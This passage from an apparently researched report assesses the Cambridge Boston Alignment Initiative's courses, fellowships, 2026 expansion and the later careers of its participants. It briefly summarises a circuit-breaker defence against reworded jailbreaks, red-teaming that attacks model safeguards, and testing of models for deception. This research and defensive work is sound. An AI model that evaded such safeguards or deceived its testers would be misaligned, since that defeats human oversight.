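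ARENA lasts four to five weeks, according to Larkin, so CAMBRIA is 25% to 40% shorter. Participants work through programming exercises in pairs and finish with a project of their own. In the first edition, they hardly used AI models for the exercises but could use them freely for the final project. Most of the group came from leading American universities, though travel allowances also brought people from Argentina, Australia and Vietnam. CAMBRIA recruited from a wider geographic area than the 2026 fellowships did.

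One participant, who had attended or worked on several other AI safety programmes, recommended the course "wholeheartedly". The participant thought the group's varied knowledge helped, because partners could teach each other and ask basic questions without embarrassment. The participant also found the teaching assistants, who included Verdun, much better than others they had met at top universities.

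The complaints were mostly about time. The schedule was so full that it was easy to get lost in the details of the code and forget what the exercise was for, and the final project was too rushed. The participant suggested cutting some of the material, adding review sessions, and organising about one social activity a week. The participant also warned people with other commitments not to attend.

This criticism comes from one enthusiastic person, but it is convincing because it follows from the course's design. Redwood Research's bootcamp left participants' own projects to an optional fourth week, while CAMBRIA fitted them into its three weeks. An extra week would probably improve the course more than any change to the exercises, though it would raise housing costs and make the course harder for people with jobs to attend.

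It is unclear when CAMBRIA first ran. Verdun's work with CBAI's fellows suggests that it was in 2025 or 2026, after the fellowships began, but Verdun could have taught the course earlier. Grantable's *Summer Research Fellowship* lists CAMBRIA among CBAI's programmes but gives no application deadline for it. The listing may mean that CBAI intends to repeat the course, but it is not evidence of a second edition.

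### The 2026 expansion

CBAI planned to double the cohort and quadruple its staff in 2026, and to run fellowships in the autumn, spring and summer. It tried to double the cohort by the summer, offering 30 places instead of 15. It also issued a public call for the spring round. The only evidence for an autumn round is the job advertisements, which give no dates or terms, so that round may not have taken place.

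The growth in staff is also hard to confirm. CBAI advertised at least six kinds of post, covering research management, programme design, fellowship operations, workshops and a new biosecurity programme. The combined salaries for three of them, a research manager, a programme associate and the head of the biosecurity programme, would be $310,000 to $400,000 a year. CBAI offered $5,000 for referring a successful candidate, compared with a $100 gift card for referring a fellow in the spring round, apparently because it expected good staff to be much harder to find than good fellows.

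Built In, which carried the advertisements, lists 17 employees for CBAI. That figure is plausible if CBAI quadrupled its staff from about four people, but the same profile gives CBAI's founding year as 1974, so the staff figure may be wrong too. Several of the advertised jobs were due to start in May 2026. Even if CBAI filled them on time, the new employees would have had only a few weeks to prepare for the largest cohort it had ever planned.

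The biosecurity programme, the AIxBio Research Fellowship, would apply the same system of mentors and research managers to the biological risks of AI. CBAI's *Research Manager, AIxBio* suggests that fellows might test what AI models can do in biology, or study how to regulate dual-use research, which could help people develop both medicines and weapons. These subjects need mentors who understand both biology and AI, but CBAI's existing network consists mainly of computer scientists and policy researchers.

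The person in charge would therefore have to recruit many of the mentors, design the selection process and manage the research managers. CBAI's *Program Lead, AIxBio* describes the fellowship as "in its early stages" and the new employee as its "founding organizer". It names as partners SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent catastrophic pandemics, and Coefficient Giving, CBAI's main funder. This suggests that the funder supported the idea, although the advertisement does not mention a grant. There is good evidence that CBAI planned the programme, but as of December 2026 it comes only from job advertisements, none of which gives a date for the first cohort.

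## Where participants went and what that shows

The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) promised at its launch to help "Cambridge and Boston students interested in pursuing careers in AI safety". Students who already want such a career may enter the field without help, so a list of successful participants is weak evidence that CBAI caused their success.

### The first fellowship cohort

CBAI has published two short lists of what its summer 2025 fellows went on to do. In the call for its spring 2026 round, CBAI said fellows had joined Goodfire and Constellation, started their own research group, and presented reports to policymakers in Washington. It also said they had been "accepted into NeurIPS and ICLR", two of the main machine-learning conferences. In a 2026 job advertisement, CBAI specified that the NeurIPS acceptance was for a spotlight paper at a workshop on mechanistic interpretability.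 It also named Redwood Research as an employer of fellows and left out Constellation.

NeurIPS workshops accept work at an earlier stage than the main conference does. A workshop spotlight is a good result for a project that began in a two-month fellowship, but it is a smaller achievement than "accepted into NeurIPS" suggests.

The ICLR claim is harder to interpret because CBAI made it in a call that closed in mid-December 2025, and ICLR usually announces decisions in January. CBAI may have updated the call later, or some fellows may have had papers at the 2025 conference, which took place before the fellowship began. Those papers would show that CBAI chose capable people, but not that it trained them. CBAI gives no titles or authors for any of the papers, so readers cannot tell what the fellows found or whether they credited CBAI.

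The lists also lack numbers. CBAI had offered up to 15 places, and its statements about jobs would be true if only two fellows had found jobs, one at Goodfire, an interpretability company in San Francisco, and one at Redwood Research in Berkeley. Constellation, a research centre also in Berkeley, runs its own fellowships, so "joined" could mean a temporary place there. CBAI has not published what the rest of the cohort did.

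Biographies published by other organisations identify two fellows, both of whom worked on governance. Lawfare's *Lam Tran* describes a summer 2025 fellow, placed jointly with the Berkman Klein Center, who is now a graduate student in science and technology policy at Georgetown University in Washington. MIT FutureTech's *Catherine Simons* describes a CBAI fellow who helped review ways of reducing AI risks and how organisations respond to them. Simons was taking a master's degree in computing at the University of Pennsylvania, after a first degree in Russian and Eurasian studies and research on free expression at PEN America. The fellowship work was a real change of direction, though Simons had also begun to retrain in computing. Neither biography mentions a degree from Harvard or MIT, so these fellows are poor examples of local students becoming researchers.

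### Research by student group members

The Harvard group has been much more open about its members' research. The AI Safety Student Team's *AISST's 2024 Summer in Research* describes about 25 papers and reports that members released from June 2024. CBAI was funding the group by then, but the review does not mention it. Three of the papers give an idea of the work:

- **Do chatbots form a picture of the user?** Oam Patel, an undergraduate who had organised the groups' 2022 research programme, contributed to this study. The researchers found that a model's internal activity encodes the user's apparent age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They then altered this internal picture while leaving the conversation unchanged. When they set the user's status to low, the model became more likely to recommend cheap flights, which showed that it was using the information.
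- **Do interpretability tools find the right things?** Logan Smith, Claudio Mayrink Verdun and Sam Marks worked on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into many separate features, only a few of them active at once. Researchers rarely know which features a language model ought to contain. The team therefore used models trained on chess and Othello, where the position on the board is known, and measured how well the features alone could reconstruct it. They also developed a cheaper way to train the autoencoders.
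- **Can a model stop itself from producing harmful text?** Rowan Wang, who had just finished a first year at Harvard, contributed to a defence called circuit breakers. Many defences look for suspicious requests, and attackers get round them by rewording the request. This one detects harmful content forming inside the model and diverts the rest of the answer, so it works against a wider range of attacks.

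This is serious research, and undergraduates did a good deal of it. Students still at Harvard College worked on about eight of the 25 items, and members who had graduated that year worked on three more. But as the AI Safety Student Team (AISST) acknowledges, "Many come to AISST equipped to contribute." Marks, Verdun and Ekdeep Singh Lubana, who had all completed doctorates, contributed to 12 of the items. Three of Verdun's papers were about uncertainty in MRI scans and had little to do with AI safety.

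MAIA counts 43 papers by its members and alumni. The same caution applies, because the total does not distinguish papers by people who learned to do research at MAIA from those by people who were already researchers when they joined.

### The founders and early organisers

The careers of the people who built the groups are easier to follow. The table covers CBAI's four founders and the four other people whom the December 2022 *Update* names as organisers of a regular programme or social event. It leaves out guest speakers and people who helped with a single task, such as opening the Harvard office.

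| Person | Role in 2022 | Later work | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xander Davies | Founded HAIST, co-founded CBAI | UK AI Security Institute | England |
| Trevor Levin | Ran retreats, co-founded CBAI | AI policy grants at Coefficient Giving | Unknown |
| Kuhan Jeyapragasan | Ran retreats, co-founded CBAI | Unpaid president of CBAI in 2024; main job untraced | Unknown |
| Alexandra Bates | Co-founded CBAI | Untraced | Unknown |
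| Sam Marks | Ran the introductory course | Safety research at Anthropic | San Francisco |
| Oam Patel | Ran the research programme | Interpretability research at Harvard in 2024; later job untraced | Unknown |
| Eric Michaud | Ran a reading group on deep learning | Research at MIT in January 2025; later job untraced | Boston area in January 2025 |
| Naomi Bashkansky | Ran weekly socials | OpenAI, from January 2025 | San Francisco area |

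Davies, Levin and Marks clearly work in AI safety or governance. Bashkansky joined a leading AI company, but it is unclear whether the post involves safety. The current main jobs of the other four have not been traced, so anywhere from three to all eight could be working in the field. None of the eight is known to have a main job near Boston today.

Some of these posts are influential. According to the MATS page *Xander Davies*, Davies leads the institute's red-teaming group, which attacks the safeguards of advanced AI models to find their weaknesses, and is also studying for a doctorate at Oxford. Marks, with Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), published a method on Anthropic's research blog for making a model report behaviours it learned in training. Another co-author, Rowan Wang, is probably the Harvard student who worked on circuit breakers.

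These careers are weak evidence of CBAI's effect, however. Davies and Levin founded it, so they must already have been interested in the subject. Levin had also been a summer fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to Open Philanthropy. Marks was experienced enough in 2022 to run a course for 130 people. At most, organising the groups gave them experience and contacts that helped them get their later jobs.

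### Did the programmes change careers?

The same question is hard to answer about ordinary participants because the student groups and the fellowship choose people for their interest and ability. They should have impressive alumni even if the programmes teach nothing.

Many participants also go through several programmes. In the year before joining OpenAI, Bashkansky held a fellowship at Constellation, an internship at the US AI Safety Institute, a short training job at Anthropic and a policy fellowship at RAND. *Our Summer 2025 Fellows*, from ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, England, lists an executive of MIT AI Alignment and a Harvard doctoral student. Each organisation could count the same person as a success, so adding up their alumni would exaggerate what they achieved together.

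There is still a reasonable case that the Boston groups helped. The *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* reports that the organisers introduced their most engaged and skilled participants to established researchers, and that newer students often told them such conversations had been very important. The organisers believed that retreat guests had "accelerated several careers", and thought the Harvard office led to many more meetings between members and beginners. A student who is already interested may not know which problems are open, whom to ask for a job, or whether the work would suit them. With an office and a few introductions, they can find out months or years sooner.

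The fellowship probably affects the people it accepts more strongly, since it pays for their time. Without the extension funding, some fellows would presumably have had to drop their projects and take other work. The student groups most plausibly contribute by speeding up careers that were already likely. That is useful in a field short of researchers, but it barely shows up in a list of employers.

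The available surveys do not establish how large these effects are. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. It asked where they worked, what they had published, whether they had received more funding and how MATS had helped them. *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply, and that their views of what MATS did for them are subjective. The survey had no comparison group, so even MATS, which has far more alumni than CBAI, has not measured what would have happened without its programme.

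Figures from a student group at Georgia Tech are more useful, because they cover people who did not continue. The group ran 16 introductory sections of six to eight students in a year, or roughly 96 to 128 people. According to *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, fewer than 20% of participants (at most about 25 people) became engaged members, but more than 90% of the group's organisers and engaged members had taken the course. Looking only at the members would make the course seem extremely effective, even though most participants did not become active in the group and some of those who did might have joined without it.

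The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative also offers a rough comparison with Boston. Its retrospective on 2025–26 lists members who went on to MATS, METR, Anthropic's fellowship, Meta's alignment team and several policy programmes. A group in Atlanta can evidently place people in the field without Boston's concentration of universities. The comparison is only rough because Georgia Tech students attended at least one of the Boston groups' weekend workshops.

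Open Philanthropy, CBAI's main funder, explains in its published grant descriptions what it paid for and how much it gave, but does not assess the results. It may have assessed them privately before renewing its support.

CBAI and the student groups could produce better evidence fairly cheaply. AISST could ask everyone who applied to its courses what they were doing two years later. Comparing the people it only just accepted with those it only just rejected would remove much of the difference in interest and ability. The same method would work for the fellowships, although with 15 or 30 places a round it would take several years to collect enough cases. Some rejected applicants would find other programmes, so the comparison would measure the value of a place in Boston over the next best option, which is the more useful figure for a donor deciding whether to pay for another year.

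### Training in Boston, working elsewhere

Boston has plenty of people who can teach mechanistic interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a survey of the field, had at least six co-authors at Harvard, MIT and Northeastern. In August 2025, Northeastern hosted the second New England workshop on the subject, and NEMI (2025) lists several poster sessions' worth of research from it. Verdun teaches the ARENA curriculum at MAIA.

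University teaching has begun to cover AI safety too. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, taught a graduate course on the subject in autumn 2025. According to Barak's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), MIT students could also apply, and applicants from both universities had to complete a preliminary assignment. Barak required a background in proofs, probability and machine learning, and invited guest lecturers from Redwood Research and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception. A student in Boston can now learn a good deal about AI safety without joining anything CBAI supports, which makes CBAI's contribution harder to isolate.

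Most of the known jobs are outside the Boston area. All the employers that CBAI names for its first fellows are in the San Francisco Bay Area, as are Anthropic and OpenAI. Davies went to Britain and Tran to Washington. In summer 2024, members of the AI Safety Student Team (AISST) went to San Francisco, London, Washington and other cities for research and internships while still students or researchers at Harvard. AISST shows the logos of organisations where former members work full time but gives no numbers, so the proportion who leave the area is unknown.

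Some of these employers also recruit in Boston without CBAI's help. The *Alumni* page of the Kempner Institute, Harvard's centre for research on natural and artificial intelligence, lists Thomas Fel, a former research fellow who went to Goodfire. For someone with that training, a CBAI fellowship is one of several routes to a job at these employers.

The jobs that do exist near Boston are mostly at universities or at CBAI itself. Stephen Casper is the clearest example of someone who stayed in the area's research community. The Harvard Crimson named Casper as a HAIST member in March 2023, and Casper was at MIT in January 2025. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Stephen Casper*, Casper has since become an assistant professor at the Harvard Kennedy School and has also been a resident at the UK AI Security Institute. Casper now works on AI safeguards, incidents and governance, and can supervise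 students who want to do the same work.
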